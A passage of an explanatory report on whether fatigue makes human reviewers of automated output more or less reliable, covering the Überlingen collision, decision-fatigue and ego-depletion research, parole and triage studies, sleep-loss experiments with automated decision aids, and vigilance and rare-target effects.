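On 1 July 2002, the crew of a Russian passenger jet followed a human controller's instruction over a correct one from an automatic system. The jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the passenger crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. Such systems coordinate with each other, and the cargo plane's had instructed its pilots to descend. The cargo crew followed their system and the passenger crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

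Human limits contributed to the disaster well before the crew had to choose. The controller was covering two workstations alone that night, and maintenance work had put some of his warning and telephone equipment out of use. German investigators found that the rules on conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew's choice was not simply prejudice against machines. The crew had no time to find out which instruction was correct, and a longer discussion would have used up the seconds they had left. International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system. People took the time to settle this on the ground so that crews would not have to decide during a flight.

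Petrov's case supports rejecting machine output and Überlingen supports obeying it, but neither shows how often people catch machine errors or wrongly override correct output. We know about such cases because of how they ended. Journalists sought out Petrov because the alarm was false, and the SEC investigated Knight because the loss was enormous. Regulators don't publish reports on firms whose staff read the warning emails and fixed the server before the market opened.

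Nobody can estimate how often officers would wrongly dismiss a missile warning, because no Soviet officer ever had to judge a real American attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have had as good a record as Petrov. The Tokyo study avoids much of this problem because it includes uneventful days. Its data cover about 873,000 combinations of company and day, and trading paused at the opening on roughly 9% of them.

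## How fatigue changes human decisions

A person near the end of a long shift may make little use of extra time. Several theories in psychology hold that fatigue serves to protect the tired person's own energy and time. Whether anyone else benefits depends on what happens when that person does less.

### Kinds of fatigue

Sleep loss can impair a doctor who has been awake for 24 hours at almost any task, including checking an automated aid. A rested inspector who has watched the same conveyor belt for three hours may also do worse than at the start. *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* describes this time-on-task effect, which also occurs in healthy people, as a growing feeling of mental fatigue with a gradual decline in performance. Decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones or pushes them towards a default, is more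 disputed. If it is real, a judge who has ruled on 20 cases by noon is in a worse state to decide the next one than a judge who has spent the morning reading.

People who have made many decisions have usually also been at work for hours, so workplace studies have trouble telling these two causes of fatigue apart. The remedy depends on the cause. A change of task should help an inspector who is tired from making repeated decisions, but a doctor who has worked long hours needs sleep.

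### What fatigue might be for

*Compensatory Effort Parallels Midbrain Deactivation during Mental Fatigue* describes fatigue as the response of a feedback system that protects the body and brain from overload. People often override this response to get their work done, which sometimes harms their health.

In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and his colleagues proposed that the feeling of mental effort measures what a person gives up by continuing a task, especially the chance to use the same mental capacity for something else. In their theory, mental fatigue doesn't mean that a person has run out of anything. *Feeling the force* explains that daydreaming is always available and pleasant, and that a hard task leaves less room for it than an easy one. If the reward for a task stays the same, continuing becomes less worthwhile over time, and the theory predicts that people will put in less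 effort. It treats the effects of sleep loss separately. *When do we experience effort?* claims there are two decisive objections to accounts like this one, which treat effort as a signal of cost.

If Kurzban and his colleagues are right, fatigue makes human reviewers less reliable. Suppose a clerk checks invoices that software has already cleared, and nearly all of them are fine. Reading one more invoice carefully rarely turns up an error, and her pay is the same either way. She will probably read less as the afternoon goes on.

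In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar prediction from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it. Fatigue makes that effort greater, so tired people would gather less information and rely more on what they already expect.

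The theory gives figures for a reviewer as well. Suppose there are two possible answers, a correct final decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and each unit of information costs λ. The reviewer then stops checking and accepts everything once the machine's accuracy reaches

1/(1 + exp(−1/λ)).

The table gives this limit for three values of λ, along with the catch rate, c, and the wrong-override rate, f, for a machine that is right 90% of the time.

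| Cost of information, λ | Reviewer stops checking at | c | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 95.3% | 55% | 0.3% |
| 2/5 | 92.4% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 1/2 | 88.1% | 0% | 0% |

When thinking takes 50% more effort, the idealized reviewer goes from catching 55% of the machine's errors to catching none. Accepting everything is reasonable for this reviewer because it gives the right answer nine times out of ten with no effort. But a missed error may harm the patient or customer far more than the reviewer. Real people don't calculate so exactly, but if a machine is usually right, a tired person who falls back on expectations will agree with it more.

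In Robert Hockey's compensatory control model, as described in *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, people do familiar work more or less automatically until an "effort monitor" registers that the demands have become too great. They can then put in extra effort to protect their main task. This makes them less comfortable and worsens their mood, as *Hybrid framework of fatigue* notes, and they can't keep it up indefinitely. Meanwhile, they do worse on secondary tasks and switch to simpler strategies. Hockey called these hidden losses latent decrements.

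How fatigue affects a reviewer's work depends on which task is her main one. If a radiologist's main goal is to find tumours the software has missed, she may keep finding them late in the day while her notes get shorter. If her main goal is to finish the list of scans, she is likely to check the software less carefully, and her manager might conclude from the usual number of scans per hour that she wasn't tired.

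*Effect of the subjective intensity of fatigue and interoception on perceptual regulation* describes fatigue as an interruption that lets people reconsider whether what they are doing is worth the effort. This related theory comes closest to the idea that fatigue protects against over-reliance, because the interruption resembles the pause that designers try to create with friction. But the theory doesn't suggest that tired people recheck the machine's answer. They reconsider the work itself, and may well decide to get through it faster.

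### Willpower as a store that runs down

According to an older theory, self-control is a limited resource that people use up. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" for this in 1998. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that takes self-control, such as the Stroop test with mismatched words and colours, while another group does an easy version. Both groups then do a second task that also takes self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

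The evidence looked strong for years but is now disputed. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a meta-analysis of 198 tests from 83 studies, which found a reliable effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, put the effect at 0.62 standard deviations, but noted that other researchers had found an effect close to zero after correcting for bias in the smaller studies.

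Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised a replication in 23 laboratories. Supporters of the theory backed the plan, and the laboratories registered their predictions in advance, according to *Developing an open science 'mindset'*. Across just over 2,100 participants, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. A randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen control about 67% of the time if the effect were 0.62, but 51% of the time if it were 0.04.

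Dang (2016), commenting on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication's first task demanded too little self-control to use it up. In the original version, participants got into the habit of crossing out every letter "e" in a text, then had to break the habit by following more complicated rules. The replication used the complicated rules without first building the habit.

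Other large tests also failed to support the theory. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* found no depletion in data from Many Labs 3, another collaboration between laboratories. A 2021 multi-site test by Kathleen Vohs and her colleagues found little or no effect. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that that test didn't settle the question either way.

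It seems fair to conclude from several large tests that a short bout of self-control has little effect on the next one, though a critic can always say that a task was too easy. We can't learn much from these experiments about fatigue in the eighth hour of a shift, so researchers have turned to records of people at work.

### Judges before lunch

The most famous field study of decision fatigue, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, mostly on parole requests. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after the break.

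Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions settle for the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation as it is. Refusing seems to have been easier. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable ones, and their written verdicts were about half as long. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the matter to a later review.

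Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, replied that the conclusion holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to the timing of the breaks. They collected data from 12 more hearing days and interviewed people who took part. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline in favorable rulings remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

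*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) shows that favourable rulings could decline before a break even if judges never tired. Glöckner simulated a perfectly rational judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break. When five minutes remain, only 12% of the cases that will end favourably are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since about 36% of all rulings were favourable, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would end favourably. The judge saves the longer cases for after the break, so favourable rulings are concentrated at the start of the next session. The simulated decline was about as steep as the decline in the real rulings.

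This explanation requires that judges can roughly estimate how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. But Glöckner found that a smaller decline in favourable rulings can arise even without foresight, because Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, and those cases were more likely to be long and end favourably.

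The size of the decline is a reason to doubt the finding. Glöckner calculates that it equals 1.96 standard deviations, about three times the effect in the ego-depletion literature before correction for bias. *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, in Nautilus, argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect that large and that researchers should dismiss the finding.

New data from the same boards suggest a smaller effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, analysed 804 parole rulings in a working paper, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. Having a lawyer did not explain the decline. Glöckner's explanation predicts that longer cases cluster at the start of sessions, but they did not clearly do so. Some decline also remained when the researchers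 left out the first three or the last three cases.

The order of cases probably mattered in this courtroom, though much less than the original graph suggests. Nobody has shown that fatigue from repeated decisions was the cause. Meier and colleagues mention hunger and bad mood as alternatives, and a break for food and rest could relieve all three.

Writers on AI in law often cite the hungry judges finding when they answer concerns about machines. Chatziathanasiou (2022) argues in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that such a doubtful finding should not motivate the use of AI in law. It would be an equally poor basis for thinking that tired people are safer.

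### Doctors and nurses late in the shift

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites work by Jeffrey Linder and colleagues, who found in 2014 that primary care physicians were more likely to prescribe antibiotics as their shift went on. The usual explanation is that a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the visit quickly, while explaining why antibiotics won't help takes time and effort. Andersson and colleagues describe an orthopaedic clinic where surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last. Outside medicine, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which became less accurate as analysts issued more of them in a day.

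Researchers have interpreted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer operations and fewer paroles as signs of decision fatigue. Andersson and colleagues complain that the theory rarely makes clear in advance which way decisions should shift, though almost any shift is easy to explain afterwards. If physicians had prescribed fewer antibiotics late in the day, someone could have attributed that to fatigue too, by calling doing nothing the default. Prescribing may also change during the day because patients who come late have different problems from those who come early.

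Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid both difficulties. They used 231,076 calls to a Swedish health advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed to see someone. A journal accepted their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for a given kind of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, which is a safe choice when a nurse hasn't learned enough to rule out something serious.

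The best comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts of nurses overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for a little over half an hour and taken four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in a nearly random order, so their callers should have been similar.

The two groups made almost the same decisions. The tired nurses rated urgency 0.05 standard deviations higher (uncertainty range: 0 to 0.10), and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher (range: 6% lower to 20% higher). Nurses gave their usual rating about half the time, so even 20% higher odds would add less than five percentage points. In a second comparison, of calls before and after breaks, both differences were small and in the opposite direction.

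In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. The small estimated effects are more persuasive than this ratio, which partly reflects the researchers' choice to allow for a very wide range of possible effects. Including absurdly large effects in that range makes "no difference" look better by comparison.

In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring a nurse at midnight are probably sicker on average, and most clinics are closed then, so this increase could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue.

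The study of nurses by Andersson and colleagues is the best field evidence so far, and it counts against decision fatigue as a general law. It is weaker evidence that tired people judge as well as rested ones, because the researchers did not measure how tired the nurses felt and had no record of whether each rating was right. Tired nurses could have given more ratings that were too high and more that were too low without changing the average. The result may also not apply to people who review machine output, since a reviewer can approve output without reading it, while a nurse has to keep listening to a worried caller.

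### The argument from defaults

If fatigue does sometimes push people towards a default, that would protect against machine error only where the default is the safe outcome. Researchers sometimes assume that it is. *Compassion and decision fatigue among healthcare workers during COVID-19 pandemic*, for example, says that tired surgeons and judges seem to take the "default–safest–option".

Meier and colleagues compared prisoners whose parole cases came early in a session with similar prisoners whose cases came late. Each place further back raised a prisoner's chance of later returning to prison by about one percentage point. If the order of cases affected reoffending only through the parole decision, then refusing parole to borderline prisoners led to more crime, even though refusal looks safe to a judge who would get the blame for a crime committed on parole.

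The size of that effect is very uncertain. Taken literally, the main estimate is that release lowered a borderline prisoner's chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points. The margin of error runs from about 13 points to 115, and a drop of more than 100 points is impossible. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the outcome requiring the least effort is also the least harmful.

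With machine output, the designer of the system chooses the default. Suppose a hospital's software recommends a higher dose of a patient's blood thinner, and the exhausted doctor doesn't look at the recommendation. The software could be designed to increase the dose at 6 p.m. unless the doctor cancels, or to leave it unchanged until the doctor approves. The automatic increase puts the patient at risk of bleeding if the recommendation is wrong, while waiting for approval leaves him at risk of a clot if it is right.

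Suppose 90% of 1,000 recommended dose changes are right. A fresh doctor blocks 40% of the wrong changes and 3% of the right ones. A tired doctor does equally well on the changes she examines, but she skips 30% of the 1,000.

| Doctor and screen | Wrong changes that take effect | Right changes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, either screen | 60 | 27 |
| Tired, change happens unless cancelled | 72 | 19 |
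| Tired, change needs approval, unexamined cases wait | 42 | 289 |
| Tired, change needs approval, doctor approves without looking | 72 | 19 |

Fatigue reduces the number of wrong changes only in the third row, because changes the doctor doesn't get to are held. Compared with the fresh doctor, the tired doctor keeps 18 more wrong changes from taking effect, but also 262 more right ones. That is an improvement only if a wrong change does about 15 times as much harm as a missing right one. A bank might accept that trade-off for large payments, because a clerk can release a legitimate payment the next morning, while the bank may never recover a fraudulent one. A hospital might not accept it for a patient who needs the higher dose tonight.

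As the last row shows, requiring approval doesn't guarantee a safe default. The outcome depends on which action takes the doctor the least effort. If the unexamined cases disappear when she goes home, that action is to leave them. But if they stay on her list until she deals with them, and rejecting one means typing out a reason, clicking "Approve" is easiest. People who repeatedly approve machine actions may start to do so by habit, which is known as approval fatigue. The screen that requires approval then gives the same results as the one that acts by itself, although it looks more cautious.

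## Sleep-deprived operators checking automated advice

The Swedish nurses had no machine to advise them, so their case does not directly test whether fatigue protects against over-reliance. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in an experiment published in 2011, which is the best support for the claim. Students who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked automated advice more carefully than they did when rested, and were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

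### A life-support system at four in the morning

The researchers trained 32 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an alarm came on and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The student could order the repair at once or first check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had checked. Half the students had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, while the others had one that also carried out the whole response once they confirmed its diagnosis.

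Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. Half did the day session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each, and the aid was available in the middle three blocks. It was right 36 times in a row, then gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. For 16 students this happened during the day, and for the other 16 at night.

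| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average time in a simple reaction test | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the needed readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students checked more at night with both versions of the aid. The researchers had thought that tired students might save effort by checking less.

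The tired students don't seem to have become suspicious of all the aid's advice. While the aid was giving correct diagnoses, their first repair order was right more than 98% of the time, with no meaningful difference between day and night, so the wrong-override rate, f, was below about 2%. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis went on to find the real fault, the catch rate, c, was 56% by day and 94% at night. With an aid that is right 36 times out of 37, a rise in f of just over one percentage point would cancel the gain from the higher catch rate at night, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a rise that small.

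The students were more careful at night, but they rated their effort higher. They also had to confirm a communication link by clicking an icon whenever it appeared, and at night they became slower at this as the session went on, even with the aid. This fits Hockey's model, in which tired people keep up their main task by letting other tasks slip.

Working at night made students better at rejecting wrong diagnoses, but it also made those with the more automated aid worse at working without it. When the researchers removed the aid for the last block, these students had much more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day. Students whose aid had only given diagnoses did not show this extra difficulty.

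### How much one wrong diagnosis can show

The difference between seven students and one is large, but it rests on a single fault. If the time of day made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 27 experiments. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, that figure would have been about once in nine, and the result would not have been statistically significant. The measurements of checking are stronger evidence because they compare the same 32 people by day and at night over many faults.

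The order of the sessions is another possible problem. Students who encountered the wrong diagnosis during the day had first used the aid at night a week earlier. They may have learned to rely on it when they most needed help and kept the habit.

An experiment by the same team, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), makes that less likely. It used the same simulation without any sleep loss. Of 42 students who had an aid, 18 (43%) followed its first wrong diagnosis, almost exactly the daytime rate in the sleep-loss experiment. In a comparison group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard and the wrong advice caused most of the errors.

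However, the rate for rested people is not always so stable. Manzey and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. If the true rate for rested students were 21%, about 12% of groups of 16 would contain at most one student who followed the wrong diagnosis, even without fatigue.

Fuller checking does not guarantee that people notice an error, either. In the sleep-loss experiment, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had looked at an average of only 62% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had looked at all of them. But in the 2012 experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, including those that contradicted it, so counting clicks would have made them seem careful. Students who rejected the diagnosis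 spent longer on each reading once the readings stopped matching it, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare some of these errors to looking without seeing.

Conditions in the sleep-loss experiment also favoured care. The researchers told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The warning did not make students check enough by day, but it gave tired students a clear idea of where to put their effort. They also had time to check. With six faults in each 40-minute block, spending about three extra seconds on each check took only about 19 seconds per block. Someone working through a continuous queue of cases would complete about 14% fewer in an hour if they slowed down to the same degree.

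Radiologists late in a shift often have such a queue. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, a review of biases in medical imaging, warns that fatigue, complexity and having too many tasks at once make automation complacency worse. This is the opposite of what happened in Berlin, but it is a general warning rather than a measurement of tired radiologists. Both could be right if tiredness makes people check more when they have time to spare and less when they have a long list.

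### The same aid without a lost night

Sleepiness depends on the time of day as well as on how long someone has been awake. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to separate the two in a NASA-funded study, *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They gave 49 people the same life-support simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without making anyone stay up all night. People tend to be least alert around 5 a.m., a low point in the body's daily rhythm.

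Part of the Berlin result appeared again. People working at 5 a.m. looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than people working at 5 p.m., including before the aid's first wrong diagnosis. They also made more checks on that diagnosis than on an earlier correct one, while the 5 p.m. group made the same number on both, but this difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

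But the extra checking did not help them find the fault. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, accuracy averaged 17%, with no sign of a difference between morning and afternoon. The same people reached 66% when the aid later became unavailable. Clegg and colleagues write that being more active helped the early group in diagnosis, but this can only refer to how thoroughly they checked, since they were not right more often.

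A likely explanation is that the NASA-funded group knew less about the system. They had about an hour of training, two or three days before the test. The Berlin students practiced for four hours and then had to pass a 45-minute skill test. If people don't know which readings should accompany a leaking oxygen valve, opening more readings won't show them that the diagnosis is wrong. The NASA-funded group was also probably less tired than the Berlin students, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of training.

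The same volunteers did a second exercise that combined four tasks, including steering a marker and watching for warning lights. Most of their results were no worse at 5 a.m., but when the steering was difficult they noticed only 64% of the red lights, down from 85% in the afternoon. Watching the lights was boring, and people generally treated it as the least important task. A reviewer whose job is to glance now and then at a system that nearly always works may be in a similar position.

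### Sonar operators awake for a day

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed results from 36 military personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. In a task close to their actual job, a program drew a dashed circle around anything that looked like the main type of target, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle. The program missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, at rates that matched equipment in service.

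The operators stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four searches, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Half of them worked without the cues in the first search, and the other half worked without them in the second. The table compares the last two searches with the earlier one in which the operators were alert and had the cues.

| Measure | Alert | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
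|---|---|---|---|
| False cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Time to finish | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

Operators accepted false cues less often when tired, as the claim about fatigue predicts, but the data fitted "no change" about as well as a change. For correct cues, the evidence favoured no change in acceptance by nearly ten to one.

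Operators could only accept or reject a cue, so the first two rows convert directly into review rates. The catch rate was 73% when operators were alert and 79% and 77% later, and they rejected between 17% and 22% of correct cues (f). At those rates, review would stop improving accuracy once the share of correct cues reached a point between 77% and 82%. The real share of correct cues is secret. Accuracy is also a poor guide because rejecting a correct cue may mean overlooking a real threat to a ship.

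Practice could explain the whole drop in false cues accepted. The tired sessions always came last, after operators had searched two other stretches of seabed. Operators who first used the cues at 7 a.m. accepted 30.9% of the false ones. Those who first used them at 6 p.m. had already done one search but were still alert, and they accepted 22.7%, about the same as the tired operators. The comparison between the two alert groups is too uncertain to prove a practice effect, but it shows why the later figures can't be attributed to fatigue.

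Practice probably also explains much of the increase in speed. Operators who worked without cues at 7 a.m. took 105 minutes on average, and those who did so at 6 p.m. took 73, although neither group was short of sleep. Smith and colleagues suggest that tired operators may also have wanted to finish sooner. In Berlin, by contrast, the students took longer to check at night.

The design also can't show whether the cues protected tired operators, because nobody worked without them at night. Smith and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which operators kept up their performance through a similar period without cues. They think expertise and learning are more likely reasons for the steady results.

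The confidence row casts the most doubt on the claim about fatigue. Operators rated how sure they were of each object they marked. A score of 1 would mean that their confidence separated correct calls from false alarms perfectly, and 0.5 that it did not separate them at all. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 because operators became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct calls stayed the same. Tired people can compensate only if they know where to be careful, and these operators had become slightly worse at telling which of their calls were doubtful.

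Trust fell too, though the cues had not changed. Smith and colleagues think fatigue was responsible but allow that repeated use may have contributed. By then the operators had seen many more harmless objects with circles around them, which could lower trust even in rested operators. They kept rejecting correct cues at about the same rate, so their lower trust had little visible effect on what they did.

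### Two hours of watching drones

Long periods of work can change how people treat advice even if they have slept. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues, 2016), 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. An aid recommended answers that were right 87% of the time for about half the students and 60% for the rest. The students reported feeling much less engaged by the end. They also agreed with the aid less often as time went on, particularly those with the less reliable aid.

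*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) gives the results in more detail. The decline was clear only in the harder of two tasks, in which students had 20 seconds to check whether the aid had marked the enemy tanks and not the friendly ones. Given how reliable the aid was, they agreed with it too often at first and too rarely by the end. Their accuracy fell in the second hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the mission was nearly over.

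The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the aid more, to save effort. They suggest that judging the aid's recommendation had become a chore, so students stopped doing it and relied on what they could see themselves. If so, fatigue replaced over-reliance with under-reliance, which would protect students from the aid's errors but also make them miss its correct advice.

Fatigue may not have caused the change. If it had, the students who felt least engaged by the end should have agreed with the aid less than the others in the second hour, but they agreed no less. Students may instead have learned how often the aid was wrong, which would also explain why agreement fell faster with the aid that made more mistakes. Overall agreement also can't show whether they were rejecting the right recommendations.

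### Care or impairment

Fatigue could protect people from over-relying on a machine in two ways. Being impaired might itself make them less likely to follow its advice, or knowing that they are impaired might lead them to take more care. If the protection comes from taking more care, a tired person who doesn't know or doesn't mind that they are tired gets none.

Impairment can explain part of the Berlin result. The students reacted more slowly at night, so some of the three extra seconds may reflect slower reactions rather than more thought. But slowness alone doesn't lead people to open more readings. It also doesn't easily explain why the students reported more effort and did worse on a less important task. We would expect both if they were concentrating on the diagnosis.

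The researchers favoured compensation for these reasons. They also cited two earlier studies in which people took fewer risks after up to 36 hours without sleep. However, *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, reports that tired people tend to value short-term rewards over long-term ones, and that two nights without sleep made people more impulsive. For a reviewer, the short-term reward is finishing a case, while the benefit of catching an error usually comes later and often goes to somebody else.

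The Berlin researchers also suggested that students checked more to stay awake. The extra monitoring at 5 a.m. in Clegg and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, because much of it took place when nothing was wrong. Staying awake is a plausible reason to click on a tank level in a quiet control room before dawn, but it would give a reviewer who is already kept busy by the work little reason to check more.

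The experiments offer more support for tired operators compensating through extra effort than for any benefit of impairment itself, but only under favourable conditions. The Berlin students knew they had been up all night, knew what to check and had time to do it. The people tested at 5 a.m. checked more but lacked the knowledge to benefit from it. The sonar operators had the knowledge but showed no clear change, and the students with the drones may have given up on the aid. Each experiment covered only a single session or night, so none can show how long anyone could keep up the extra effort, for example through a week of night shifts.

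If the Berlin students were protected by being careful, rested people can be careful too. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing the aid fail affected people's later behaviour more strongly than seeing it work well. A hospital could therefore show doctors a few wrong recommendations in training, at a time when they are alert enough to learn from them.

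## Approving or dismissing machine output many times a day

The Berlin students had six diagnoses to check every 40 minutes. Many reviewers get far more output than that, nearly all of it harmless, and have to approve or dismiss each item with a click. They tend to stop looking closely even if they have slept well, and the outcome then depends on which click is easier.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

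People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) drew on earlier experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that making operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

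People supervise automation less well when they have other work to do at the same time. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues with a simple flight simulator. Participants detected over 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines by hand. They detected far fewer when an automated system monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel. The decline disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

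Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that, in the same line of research, complacency was greatest when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. They also note that shifting attention to other work may be rational if the machine is seldom wrong. Two teams put the automated display in the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate complacency. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands while thinking about the rest of a project resembles the participants who had to steer while monitoring the automation.

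### Rare errors are easier to miss

Rarity itself also makes people miss things, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a target in cluttered images. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

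Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when they read them in a set containing many, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches by game players looking for illegal items. The players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They seem to have adjusted to how common each item was. A reviewer could likewise stay alert to a machine's usual mistakes and overlook an unusual one.

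Suppose reviewers of machine output missed errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. Among 1,000 outputs from a machine that is right half the time, they would miss 35 of the 500 errors. If the machine were right 99% of the time, they would miss three of the ten errors. The better machine is still much safer overall, but reviewers are about four times as likely to miss each of its errors, and they examine 143 outputs for every error they catch instead of about two.

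Even a perfectly conscientious reviewer would catch a smaller share of a better machine's errors. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For right outputs these impressions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for wrong outputs the same curve with mean 2. The reviewer rejects everything above a threshold, t. There are two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output corrects it and rejecting a right one spoils it. If the machine's accuracy is a, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is

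t = 1 + ½ ln(a/(1 − a)).

| Machine accuracy | Best threshold | Catch rate, c | Wrong-override rate, f | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row, and checking takes no time or effort. But as errors become rarer, a suspicious-looking output is more likely to be right, so it makes sense to let more of them pass. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled right output, the reviewer of the 99% machine should lower the threshold, which would catch 44% of errors and spoil 1.6% of right outputs. Reviewers will do that only if missed errors matter as much to them as to the people who would be harmed.

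Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, note that eye-tracking studies found that people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them. They had 60 people search for a coloured letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After each of a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person's mind had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The evidence is correlational and relies on people's own reports, so it doesn't establish that mind wandering caused the misses.

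People whose minds had wandered were also less accurate and took longer to report that there was no target, so their slowness was a sign of inattention rather than care.

### Losing the skill to take over

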